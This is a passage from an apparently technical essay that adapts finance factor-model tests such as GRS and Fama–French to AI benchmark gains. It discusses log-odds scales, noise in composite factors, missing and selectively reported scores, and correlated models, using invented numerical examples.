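A score near the ceiling has a small standard error in percentage points but a large one in log-odds. A model that scores 98% on about 200 questions has made only about four mistakes, and one more or one fewer would change the odds considerably. Astra's score of 97.6% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 1.0 in log-odds.

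Guessing adds more noise, multiplying the standard error by √(s/(s − c)), where s is the score before correction. On a four-option test with 198 questions and a corrected share of 50%, the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.18.

These errors break the GRS test's assumption that the residuals have the same covariance matrix in every period. With 198 open questions, the noise variance is 0.046 for a gain from 50% to 73% and 0.31, nearly seven times as large, for a gain from 90% to 98%. These figures assume the two scores have independent errors. When both models answer the same questions, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and this effect partly cancels out in the gain, so the true noise is smaller.

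Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise that varies between runs. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes in land seen from satellites, includes results for 226 questions that each model answered three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 13 questions, and GPT-6 Luna on 100. Based on these counts, averaging very many runs would remove about 19% of the sampling variance for Opus 5.5 and 61% for Luna. Three runs achieve two-thirds of that reduction. The variance that repeated runs cannot remove comes from the limited selection of questions, so only a longer benchmark can reduce it.

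**Weighting** gives noisy gains less influence. Each gain's weight should be one divided by its total residual variance, which includes real differences between models as well as test noise. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the total variance of the gain from 90% to 98% is only 2.3 times that of the gain from 50% to 73%. Its weight should therefore be 2.3 times smaller, rather than the seven times smaller that test noise alone would imply. The weights should also be calculated from predicted scores. If they were calculated from observed scores, a model that reached 99% by luck would get a large estimated error, and its score would count for less because it was high.

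If every benchmark gets the same weight for a given pair of models, and the weights correctly describe how the covariance matrix changes, a version of the GRS test still has an exact F distribution. But benchmarks often need different weights, because one may be near its ceiling while another is at 50%. The regressions then no longer share the same weighted factors, so a bootstrap is more practical. Neither method removes noise in the composite itself, and that noise distorts the loadings.

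### Getting more information from a saturated benchmark

Marking an easy benchmark more strictly can keep it useful for longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four related questions. The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants of a question, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

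In log-odds, the range among these five models widens from about 0.7 to 1.1. Strict marking also produces more failures to count. If a model must succeed four times in a row and its errors are independent, a score of 98% becomes 92% and a score of 96% becomes 85%. The log-odds gap between the two scores hardly changes (0.71 before, 0.75 after), but the strict scores are based on about four times as many failures. In practice errors aren't independent, because a model may fail every version of one question, so the strict score partly measures consistency as a separate ability.

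How a model reached its answers also provides information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of correctly solved questions could predict performance on harder ones. The most successful method, in which a language model compared pairs of transcripts, reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 over 16 newer models.

The comparison used a very weak baseline, which assigned every new model the average capability of the older ones. The method still failed to beat it in four of ten mathematics and science tests covering each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. Transcripts clearly contain information that saturated scores lack, but using them to fill in log-odds scores could create alphas just when a new kind of model appears, because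 the judge's errors would then affect many models in the same direction.

### Log-odds as a choice of scale

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against all such scales. The curve that converts scores into capability determines which improvements count as equal, and other curves can fit benchmark data just as well. The table compares two improvements on four scales. The probit scale uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, and the last scale measures how much the logarithm of the failure rate falls.

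| Scale | From 50% to 73.1% | From 95% to 98.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23.1 | 3.1 |
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probit | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Log of failure rate | 0.62 | 0.97 |

An improvement from 95% to 98% is equal to one from 50% to 73% in log-odds, about 30% smaller on the probit scale and 56% larger on the failure scale. It may matter little to a user who has to check every answer, but it may matter more than the improvement from 50% to 73% to someone who wants to stop checking.

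All four scales rank models on a benchmark in the same order, so whether a successor improved doesn't depend on the scale. But the choice of scale can change the size of a gain, the loading, the alpha and the GRS statistic. It can also change a small second factor if that factor comes mainly from benchmarks near their limits.

The choice of scale matters less when a benchmark and the composite cover the same range of scores at the same time, because changing the scale stretches both in the same way. If their scores were identical for every model, the loading would be 1 and the alpha zero on any of these scales. Alphas are most doubtful when a benchmark is near its floor or ceiling while the composite is mid-range. Repeating the test on the probit and failure scales is an easy check, and an alpha that changes sign between them is weak evidence of unusual progress.

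All of these curves assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which we can only shift or stretch. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, and we cannot test intercepts. Log-odds do have a definite meaning, because they are the logarithm of the odds of answering a benchmark's questions correctly. An alpha in log-odds therefore describes those odds. To interpret it as a difference in mathematical or coding ability, we must also assume that ability rises in proportion to log-odds.

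## Building the capability factors

Any weighted sum of the benchmarks' log-odds gains can serve as the factor in the regression. To see why, suppose a single capability drives all the scores, so that benchmark *j* gains bⱼ for each unit by which capability rises, plus a residual. A composite with weights wⱼ then gains B = Σwⱼbⱼ per unit of capability. The benchmark's loading on the composite is bⱼ/B, and the composite's average gain is B times the average rise in capability. Their product is bⱼ times the average rise, which is the benchmark's expected gain, so the intercept is zero whatever the weights. The weights matter when the composite contains noise or when there is more than one capability.

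### A composite of all benchmarks

The average gain over a broad set of benchmarks takes the place of the stock market's return. Anyone can recalculate this average, and the intercept still measures progress beyond what overall progress predicts.

Any measure of overall progress depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. In the overall stock market return, each company counts in proportion to its market value. In 1991, the small-company group that Fama and French used for SMB contained 3,616 of 4,797 companies but only about 8% of the total value. Benchmarks have no market value to use as weights. An equal average of 12 coding benchmarks and three knowledge benchmarks gives coding 80% of the weight merely because there are more coding benchmarks. Averaging within each domain first, and then across domains, prevents this.

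The Epoch Capabilities Index is a ready-made alternative. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, log-odds scores are linear in capability, so regressions on gains in the index should also have zero intercepts. But Epoch AI fits the index jointly to all its data, so new scores can change old models' values. A test should therefore use one saved version. The index also includes many of the benchmarks that someone might want to test, a problem discussed below. Ho and colleagues published their code, so a researcher can refit the index without those benchmarks.

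### Differences between groups of benchmarks

A second factor can describe the direction of progress. One candidate is the average gain on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with software tools, minus the average gain on knowledge benchmarks. Like SMB and HML, it has a natural zero, the point at which both groups gain equally.

Agentic benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so subtracting the knowledge average from the agentic average can mix the effects of type and difficulty. In an invented example, every hard benchmark gains 0.6 on average and every easy one gains 0.3, whatever its type. Four of five agentic benchmarks are hard, but only one of five knowledge benchmarks is. The agentic average is 0.54 and the knowledge average is 0.36, a difference of 0.18 that comes entirely from difficulty.

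Crossed sorts like those behind SMB and HML solve this problem. The benchmark version is

½(hard agentic + easy agentic) − ½(hard knowledge + easy knowledge)

In the example, this gives ½(0.6 + 0.3) − ½(0.6 + 0.3) = 0. When there are several sorts, a factor can average over all of them. The Tuck School of Business's *Description of Fama/French 5 Factors (2x3)* defines SMB as the average of three small-minus-big differences, one each from the sorts on book-to-market ratio, profitability and investment. Much less of this is possible with benchmarks, because 20 benchmarks give an average of only five per group, and easy agentic benchmarks may be hard to find.

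The regressions should include both the composite and the difference factor. Fama and French's stock portfolios had large intercepts when regressed on SMB and HML without the market factor. Similarly, the composite is needed to explain why benchmark scores rise at all.

The intercept in the two-factor regression is the progress that remains after accounting for overall progress and the tilt toward agentic work. If the composite is the average of the two groups, using the groups themselves as the two factors gives the same intercepts and GRS statistic. Only the loadings change, so we can't use the test to decide whether "general capability plus a tilt" is a better description than "agentic capability and knowledge".

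Regressing the second factor on the composite shows whether the second factor can help explain average gains. *Model Comparison with Sharpe Ratios* describes a method for judging factor models partly by how well each one explains the average returns of the other's factors. Suppose the agentic-minus-knowledge factor averages 0.10 and has a loading of 0.25 on a composite that averages 0.4. The composite then predicts the full 0.10, so the second factor doesn't help explain average gains, although it may still describe how gains move together.

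Adding a factor can also hide what the test is meant to detect. If developers train specifically for agentic benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks rise more than general progress predicts. With the composite alone, this extra progress would appear as positive alphas, but the difference factor takes it as given, so the alphas can disappear. Cochrane similarly notes that factor models in finance price assets relative to the factors without explaining what determines the factors' own rewards.

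### Factors extracted from the data

Principal component analysis (PCA) can choose the weights instead. It doesn't rely on anyone's idea of which benchmarks belong together.

Because PCA works on centred data, its components average zero and can't account for any average gain. Applying the PCA weights to the original gains fixes this. For example, suppose PCA gives weights of 0.8 to a coding benchmark and 0.6 to a knowledge benchmark, whose gains average 0.49 and 0.28. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into 4/7 and 3/7, and the factor's average gain is 0.40. A third benchmark with a loading of 0.8 and an average gain of 0.32 then has an intercept of zero, since 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, whereas its intercept with the centred component would be 0.32.

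Later components often have positive and negative weights that nearly cancel, so dividing by their sum would be a mistake. Dividing is also unnecessary, because rescaling a factor doesn't change the intercepts. The same fix works for factor analysis whenever its factor values are weighted sums of the data.

Even after this repair, the intercept means something slightly different. PCA captures only variation, so it misses perfectly steady progress. If every new model gained an extra 0.2 on coding benchmarks, the 0.2 would appear as alpha.

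Extracted weights can also fit chance patterns in one data set. Kearns criticises PCA for explaining variance greedily, which produces capabilities that don't carry over well to new tasks. His own model, which also allows for measurement error, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. For a GRS test, it is safer to estimate the weights on models from one group of developers and apply them to models from another. With only a few dozen gains, though, a plain composite is usually better.

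### Why training compute can't be a factor

Training compute is unsuitable as a factor for the zero-intercept test, although it drives much of AI progress and has a clear zero, meaning no increase from one model to the next. The test also requires the reward for one unit of loading to equal the factor's own average, and compute doesn't meet this requirement because models also improve for other reasons.

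Suppose capability rises by cx + q, where x is the growth in the logarithm of compute, c is the effect of compute, and q is progress from better algorithms and data. If a benchmark has a loading of b on capability, its score rises by b(cx + q) on average. If x and q are unrelated, regressing these score gains on x gives a slope of bc and an intercept of b times the average of q.

Suppose capability rises by 0.40 per release, with 0.15 from compute and 0.25 from other sources. A benchmark with a loading of 1 gets an intercept of 0.25, and one with a loading of 0.6 gets 0.15. With enough data, the GRS test would reject, even though one capability explains every benchmark perfectly. In reality, the other sources are not small. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming more efficient somewhat faster than earlier work had suggested.

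Parameter count has the same defect, and a successor can even be smaller than its predecessor and still be better.

One remedy is to use the weighted sum of gains that follows compute most closely as the factor. Another is to estimate the reward from the benchmarks by regressing their average gains on their loadings. This second approach tests only whether average gains are proportional to loadings, as they are in the illustration. Cochrane shows that estimating the reward this way removes one degree of freedom per factor from the test.

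Kearns suggests it is more natural to use model size to help explain capabilities, and capabilities to explain scores. By the same logic, we can leave compute out of the benchmark regressions and regress the composite's gains on compute separately.

### Testing a composite on its own parts

If the composite is an exact weighted sum of the tested benchmarks, the GRS statistic is undefined. Regressing the composite on itself gives an intercept of zero, a loading of one and no residuals. Least squares is additive, so the weighted sum of the benchmarks' regressions must give the same result, with weighted intercepts that add up to zero and weighted residuals that cancel in every observation. The residual covariance matrix is therefore singular, and the GRS statistic requires its inverse.

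An invented example with two equally weighted benchmarks shows this:

| Release | Coding gain | Knowledge gain | Composite gain | Coding residual | Knowledge residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Coding has a loading of 1.2 and an intercept of 0.05, so knowledge must have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.05. Each residual variance is 0.0002 and the covariance is −0.0002. The determinant of the covariance matrix S is therefore zero, so S⁻¹, which the GRS formula uses, doesn't exist. More observations wouldn't change this. Because of rounding errors, some software may return a huge, meaningless statistic instead of an error message. *Multivariate Tests of the CAPM* assumes that the market is not a combination of the tested portfolios and includes a check that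 S has an inverse.

We can compute the statistic if we drop one benchmark from the test, and the result is the same whichever one we drop. This version can validly test whether another weighting of the same benchmarks would measure progress more reliably. But it is a poor test of whether the benchmarks share one capability, because the composite also includes each benchmark's own noise.

Suppose the factor is the equally weighted average of ten benchmarks, each with a true loading of 1 and an alpha of zero. General progress has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Nine benchmarks have a residual variance of 0.16, and the tenth has three times as much. In a long sample, the noisy benchmark's estimated loading is 1.16 and its estimated alpha is −0.064, while the others each have an estimated alpha of 0.007. The noisy benchmark seems to lag behind general progress only because its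 own noise is part of the factor and inflates its loading.

The remedy is to build the factors from one set of benchmarks and test them on another. When Fama and French did this with separate halves of their stocks, the loadings stayed close to the original ones and the intercepts close to zero. The F-tests became weaker because portfolios with half as many stocks are noisier.

It makes sense to split the benchmarks in each domain in half, so that the set used to build the factors and the set used to test them both contain coding, mathematics and knowledge. Different versions of the same benchmark should stay in the same set, because separating them would make the two sets overlap. The standard GRS test needs the same factors in every regression, so it won't work if each tested benchmark gets its own composite of all the others.

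The result from a single split may be due to chance, so the test should use many random splits. Twenty benchmarks can be divided into two sets of ten in 92,378 ways. Because the splits all share the same data, the tests are not independent. Doubling the median p-value is a cautious way to combine them, and it remains valid however strongly the splits depend on one another.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used random splits for a related purpose in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 163 tasks and repeatedly set aside ten models. They estimated a general ability and several narrower ones for each of these from a few answers, then predicted its scores on 112 tasks for which they had used none of its answers. After only 16 questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points, so a small set of questions can be enough to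 predict performance on other tasks fairly well. But they had already estimated how hard each question was from the other 55 models' answers, so the predictions don't test whether intercepts are zero. The main analysis also left out reasoning models.

Published indices can overlap too. Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices use subsets of the benchmarks in its general index, so regressing either on the general index partly regresses it on itself. The cybersecurity index is better suited to such a regression because it includes many benchmarks that the general index lacks.

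A more demanding check is to sort the test set by a characteristic that was not used to build the factors. Fama and French did this with the ratio of earnings to price. The 20% of companies with the highest ratios had an alpha of 0.46% a month with the market factor alone and 0.08% with all three factors. The model did less well on companies that paid no dividends, which still had an alpha of −0.23% with a t-statistic of −2.30. Benchmarks could be grouped by year of publication or by whether their questions are public.

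### Noise in the composite

Building the factor from one set of benchmarks and testing it on another removes the overlap, but the composite is still noisy. This noise biases the loadings, whereas noise in a tested benchmark only ends up in the residuals.

Suppose the composite's gain is the true general gain plus unrelated noise that averages zero. The composite's *reliability*, r, is the share of its variance that comes from the true gain. Least squares estimates a benchmark's loading by dividing the covariance between benchmark and composite by the composite's variance. The noise does not change the covariance but raises the variance, so a true loading b shrinks to rb.

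The composite's average gain, m, is still correct. The benchmark's average gain is bm, and the regression accounts for only rbm of it. The remainder is a false intercept:

bm − rbm = b(1 − r)m

With a loading of 1, a reliability of 0.8 and an average gain of 0.4, the false intercept is 0.08. Every benchmark with a positive loading gets a positive alpha, so they all appear to outpace general progress.

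More observations make this worse because the bias stays the same size but becomes easier to detect. Suppose we test ten benchmarks of this kind, each with a residual standard deviation of 0.4, and the composite's gains also have a standard deviation of 0.4. The GRS statistic averages about 1.5 with 60 gains and 3.3 with 300. With 300 gains, the 5% cut-off is about 1.9, so the test would usually reject a one-capability model even if it were true.

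The rejection would be correct about the composite, because a less noisy weighting would measure progress more reliably, but wrong about capability. The same ambiguity arises in finance, where a stock index may be measured accurately and still be an imperfect proxy for the true market portfolio (Meng, Hu and Bai, 2011, *OLIVE*).

**Adding more benchmarks** is the most direct remedy, because the movements specific to each one average out. The table assumes that true progress has a variance of 0.128 and that each benchmark adds independent movement with a variance of 0.16.

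| Benchmarks in the composite | Reliability | False intercept for a loading of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.024 |

Adding questions reduces only the sampling error in the scores. If this error makes up half of the variation specific to each benchmark, doubling the number of questions in the five-benchmark composite lowers the false intercept from 0.080 to 0.063.

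**Instruments** can remove the bias without removing the noise. An instrument here is a second composite, Z, from benchmarks that are neither in the first composite, F, nor in the test. The loading is then

covariance of the benchmark with Z ÷ covariance of F with Z

If the noise in F, in Z and in the tested benchmark is unrelated, only true progress contributes to either covariance, and the shrinkage disappears. In the five-benchmark example, ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.128/0.160 = 0.8, while using the instrument gives 0.128/0.128 = 1. The correlation between two equally reliable composites also estimates r, so it shows how large the shrinkage is.

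Meng, Hu and Bai's method uses the returns on all other assets as instruments and still works when there are more instruments than observations. They applied it to a model with macroeconomic factors, which are often badly measured. The model explained 31% of the differences in average returns without the method and 80% with it. The method made almost no difference to the Fama–French three-factor model, whose factors come from stock returns and contain little error. Composites of a few noisy benchmarks probably fall between these two cases.

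An instrument doesn't help if it shares the factor's errors. Meng, Hu and Bai criticise an earlier study that used portfolios sorted by company size as both factors and instruments and found nearly the same results as with ordinary regression. Two composites would share an error if an evaluator ran one model with too short a time limit on every benchmark. Even with good instruments, the exact F distribution no longer applies, so the test needs a bootstrap.

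Averaging the tested benchmarks into domain groups also reduces noise, but it can hide the nonzero alphas we want to find. Two coding benchmarks with alphas of 0.2 and −0.2 would have an average alpha of zero. *Empirical Tests of Asset Pricing Models with Individual Assets* (Jegadeesh, Noh and colleagues, 2018) raises this objection to portfolios, which might mask features of individual stocks.

### Weak factors and the factor zoo

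A factor is weak if the tested assets barely respond to it, as is true of many macroeconomic factors in finance. A weak factor is most misleading when we have to estimate its reward, as with compute. A benchmark with an average gain of 0.4 and an estimated loading of 0.05 implies a reward of 8 per unit of loading. If the estimated loading had by chance been −0.05, the implied reward would be −8. A meaningless factor can therefore seem to explain average gains and can distort the estimated rewards of the other factors.

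A weak factor made of gains does less harm because we know its average, but it can still reduce the test's power. If the composite has a Sharpe ratio of 1 and we add an unrelated factor with the same ratio, the term 1 + m′V⁻¹m rises from 2 to 3, and the GRS statistic falls by a third even if no intercept changes. Before running the test, we should check that the loadings on each factor are jointly different from zero.

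Finance researchers have proposed hundreds of factors, known collectively as the *factor zoo*. Among 300 useless candidates, about 15 would pass a test at the 5% level by luck. A Bonferroni correction for 300 tests would require a t-statistic of about 3.8 instead of 2. Harvey et al. proposed a stricter standard in 2016. *Beta Uncertainty* reports that stocks with uncertain betas have lower average returns and that this finding meets the 2016 standard.

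Factors could multiply even faster with benchmarks than in finance, since 20 benchmarks allow 92,378 different factors of the form "these ten minus the other ten". Someone who looks at the gains first doesn't even need to search, because the weights that give the highest Sharpe ratio in the sample, Ω⁻¹μ, always produce a factor that leaves every intercept at exactly zero. Zero intercepts are therefore evidence only if the choice of factor didn't depend on them.

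Researchers should write down the benchmarks, weights, groups, score scale and method of splitting before seeing the test, and report every version they tried. Models released after the factors are fixed then provide a test that nobody could have tuned the factors to pass.

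## Missing scores, selected scores and related models

The GRS test assumes no missing data, since a stock portfolio has a return every month, but most cells in a matrix of benchmark scores are empty. In the data behind the four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 94% of the cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They reached 23.3% only by merging near-duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores.

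Missing scores are a bigger problem for gains, because each gain needs two scores. If 23.3% of the scores were present at random, only about 5% of the gains could be computed.

### Why scores are missing

The gaps are not random, because developers choose which results to publish. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that they can report only the benchmarks on which a model does well. They also stop running old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Saturation is the likely reason, but a developer may also omit a benchmark for strategic reasons or because of its cost, and we can't tell which reason applies from the missing score alone.

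Cost matters most for agentic benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, because Opus 4.1 was expected to cost about $20,000 to run.

Missing scores can create a large alpha if they were left out because the results were bad, but they do little harm if they are missing because of a tight budget that had nothing to do with the results. Suppose a benchmark has a true loading of 1 and a true alpha of zero. The composite's gains have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the benchmark's residuals also have a standard deviation of 0.4, and both are normally distributed. If developers hide every result in which the new model did worse than the old one, 24% of the observations are lost, and a regression on the rest gives a loading of 0.70 and an alpha of 0.27. The hidden results come mostly from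 releases with little general progress, so the results that remain from those releases tend to have positive residuals.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of strategic reporting or of training aimed at particular benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability twice, first from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and then from benchmarks that none had. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on average. For comparison, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant (average p-value 0.22), but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a modest bias.

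### Filling the gaps

Matrix completion estimates missing scores from the existing ones by assuming that a few factors drive them all. This works well for predicting a score, but the test is meant to check that assumption.

In the following invented example, the coding benchmark has gains for only the first three of six releases. We can fill in the other three with a one-factor model, in which the coding gain is a loading times the composite gain. The loading that best fits the three known gains is 1.3. Fitting an ordinary regression line with an intercept instead gives a coding gain of 0.14 + 1.0 × the composite gain.

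| Release | Composite gain | Coding gain | Filled in, no intercept | Filled in, with intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.37 | | |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | | |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.77 | | |
| 4 | 0.2 | missing | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.4 | missing | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.6 | missing | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Running the factor regression on each version of the data gives these results:

| Data | T | Alpha | R² | GRS statistic | 5% cut-off |
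|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gains only | 3 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.6 | 161 |
| Filled in, no intercept | 6 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Filled in, with intercept | 6 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 12.4 | 7.7 |

Both methods raise R², so the factor seems to explain more of the movement. The one-factor model also halves the alpha, because its three invented gains have an alpha of zero. The regression line does not change the alpha but makes it look significant. Its three invented gains lie exactly on the line, so the test counts them as evidence although they contain no new information.

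Real completion methods resemble the one-factor model more than the regression line. They usually fill in scores, not gains, and the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose gives each benchmark its own offset. That offset cancels when we subtract one filled-in score from another for the same benchmark, leaving a sum of loadings times changes in the factors, which is the form a gain takes under the null hypothesis. Adding random noise to the filled-in scores would restore the scatter but not the missing alpha.

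Leaving the gaps empty is better. A likelihood-based method can use incomplete rows as they are, as long as every benchmark has a free intercept. But the usual versions assume that, given the scores we have, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value.

### Correcting for unpublished scores

The economist James Heckman developed a correction in 1979 for data that are missing because of their values. It uses two equations, one for the score and one for whether anyone publishes it:

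score = f(x) + ε

published if w′γ + u > 0

Here x and w are the things we know about the model and benchmark, and ε and u are normally distributed errors with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, developers tend to publish results that are better than x would predict. Among published scores, the average of ε is then no longer zero but

ρσλ, with λ = φ(w′γ)/Φ(w′γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term λ is large when publication was unlikely. If a developer publishes a score that we expected it to leave out, the score is probably a good one. The simplest version of the method first estimates the probability of publication, then adds λ to the score regression as an extra variable.

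Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried this on results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, he took the eight datasets with the most results. He predicted both publication and score from the same information, which was the dataset and how well the method had done on the others. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The remaining estimates implied biases in different directions, with 0.87 for one pair of image recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation.

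The correction failed because no variable in the data affected publication without also affecting the score. Without such a variable, λ depends only on variables already in the score regression and is close to a linear function of them over much of its range, so the regression can't separate the effect of selection from the ordinary effect of those variables. In Howe's simulations with a true ρ of 0.9, the two-step method had a bias of 0.002 in the under-sampled region when the data included a variable that affected only publication. Without one, the bias was 0.778, larger than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

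Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as candidates. Page limits might work for academic papers, but a developer's own report has none. A release date explains why an old model has no score on a new benchmark, but new benchmarks also tend to be harder, so the analysis would have to control for difficulty. An evaluator's budget is another possibility, though expensive models are often more capable.

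Without a good variable, we can still calculate how low the missing results would have to be to cancel the published ones. Suppose 20 published gains exceed their predictions by an average of 0.20, and five gains are missing. For the average across all 25 to be zero, the missing gains would have to fall below their predictions by an average of 0.80. If the residual standard deviation is 0.4, that is two standard deviations, so hidden results alone are an unlikely explanation.

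### Best scores, hard questions and retired benchmarks

Even a complete matrix can contain selected scores. Many models now have several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, and Ho and colleagues take the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. With four equally good settings and independent errors of 0.14 in log-odds, the excess is also about 0.14. When a model is compared with its predecessor, this excess cancels if the predecessor also had four settings, but all of it counts as progress if the predecessor had only one.

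Developers can do the same thing before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models, before releasing Llama 4. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so testing 27 of them leaves less scope for luck than testing 27 unrelated models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that the 27 variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the variants are.

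Picking the top model on a leaderboard has a similar effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that luck inflates the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the top score was 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points, or about 0.05 in log-odds. That matters little for a gain of 0.4 in log-odds. It matters more for a series of record scores, because 7 of the 13 new records on that benchmark in 2025 were improvements of less than 0.9 points. Following every model in a developer's line avoids the problem.

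**Hard questions** create a different bias. Designers who want a difficult benchmark may keep only the questions that a current model gets wrong. Suppose they start with 1,000 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right in one half and a 10% chance in the other. It fails about 700, which become the benchmark, so its official score is zero. If it took the test again, it would get about 24% right, because it failed some of those questions by bad luck. A successor with the same ability would also score about 24%, which would look like a large improvement.

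The bias is smaller when designers select whole tasks rather than individual questions, because luck averages out over the many questions in a task. BBH is one such benchmark, which Hardy and colleagues describe as the 23 hardest tasks from a larger collection called BIG-bench. In either case, the remedy is to leave out gains measured from a model the designers used to make the selection.

**Retirement** removes benchmarks at the end of their use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which measures how often leading developers set new records, cuts off MMLU, GSM8K and BBH after the last record on each. This is reasonable for timing records, but a test of average gains would then include series that always end with a new record.

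Retirement also removes the benchmarks with the fastest progress. A score must rise by 5.9 units of log-odds to go from 5% to 95%. A benchmark whose score rises by 0.4 per release lasts about 15 releases, while one with an additional alpha of 0.2 lasts about 10. After 12 releases only the slower one is still in use, so a test limited to current benchmarks would miss the positive alpha. Retired benchmarks should stay in the data for the period when they could still measure progress.

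Stock data have the opposite problem from benchmark data, because the failures go missing rather than the fast risers. A database that covers only companies still trading leaves out the bankruptcies, so average returns look too high. A data provider may also add a company's earlier records only after it has done well. Fama and French guarded against this by excluding companies until they had been in the accounting database for two years. AI models can disappear too. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had removed 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and 64% of those were open models. Such removals can cut short the model lines of developers who publish their models' weights.

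Fama and French sorted stocks into test portfolios by size and book-to-market ratio because earlier research had linked both to average returns. Such portfolios make the test demanding, but if the earlier pattern was partly luck, a test on the same decades of data will reject a correct model too often. Testing coding benchmarks because coding seemed to be improving unusually fast would create the same problem. Among 20 benchmarks with true alphas of zero and independent errors, the highest t-statistic averages about 1.9. As with factors, the remedy is to test the chosen benchmark on models released afterwards.

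### Related models

Related models also distort the test because they make T larger than the number of independent observations. Many models are fine-tuned copies of others or merges that average the parameters of several models. Hardy and colleagues warn that the thousands of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard come from a small number of base models, so treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

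If five companies each build a product on the same open model and all switch to its successor, the data contain five gains from only one new base model. If this happens 12 times, T is 60. With a correlation of 0.8 between the residuals in each group of five, the variance of an intercept is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 times the value the formula gives, so the 60 gains carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. Even if every alpha were zero, the GRS statistic for ten benchmarks would average more than 4, which is above the 5% cut-off of 2.0.

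The right correlation is hard to guess. Yang and Chen studied five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model on two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. When they pooled all the questions, the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.90. The sampling errors in the models' average scores had a correlation of only 0.46, because most of that error came from GSM8K, the shorter benchmark, where the models differed more. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of MMLU instead of single questions, that correlation was 0.92. A factor regression depends on the correlation between residual gains, which none of these figures measures.

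Hardy and colleagues also estimated that the people and organisations who submit models accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for model architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. The 9% includes differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record, so it is not pure noise.

They then ranked the models by the general factor after adjusting for such influences. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there, while about 90% of those in the top tenth remained in the top tenth. The reshuffling at the top is partly due to the rankings measuring different things, since a model tuned to follow instructions can have a high average score without being high on the general factor. It is still a good reason not to build a data set from leaderboard winners.

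Models released at about the same time are also related, in a looser sense, and this affects the correlations that motivated the search for common factors. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. One passage in Epoch AI's analysis reverses these two numbers, but the summary on the same page and Epoch AI's newsletter both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category.

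The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that a benchmark's subject matters less than one might expect. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and both benchmarks must rank those five identically for the result to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.4 among models of the same age, and progress over time adds four times the same-age variance to both, the correlation across all ages is (0.4 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.88. A wide range of capability raises a general factor's share of the variance in the same way. Using gains removes much of this effect, although a long gap between releases still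 raises the gains on every benchmark together.

### Choosing the data

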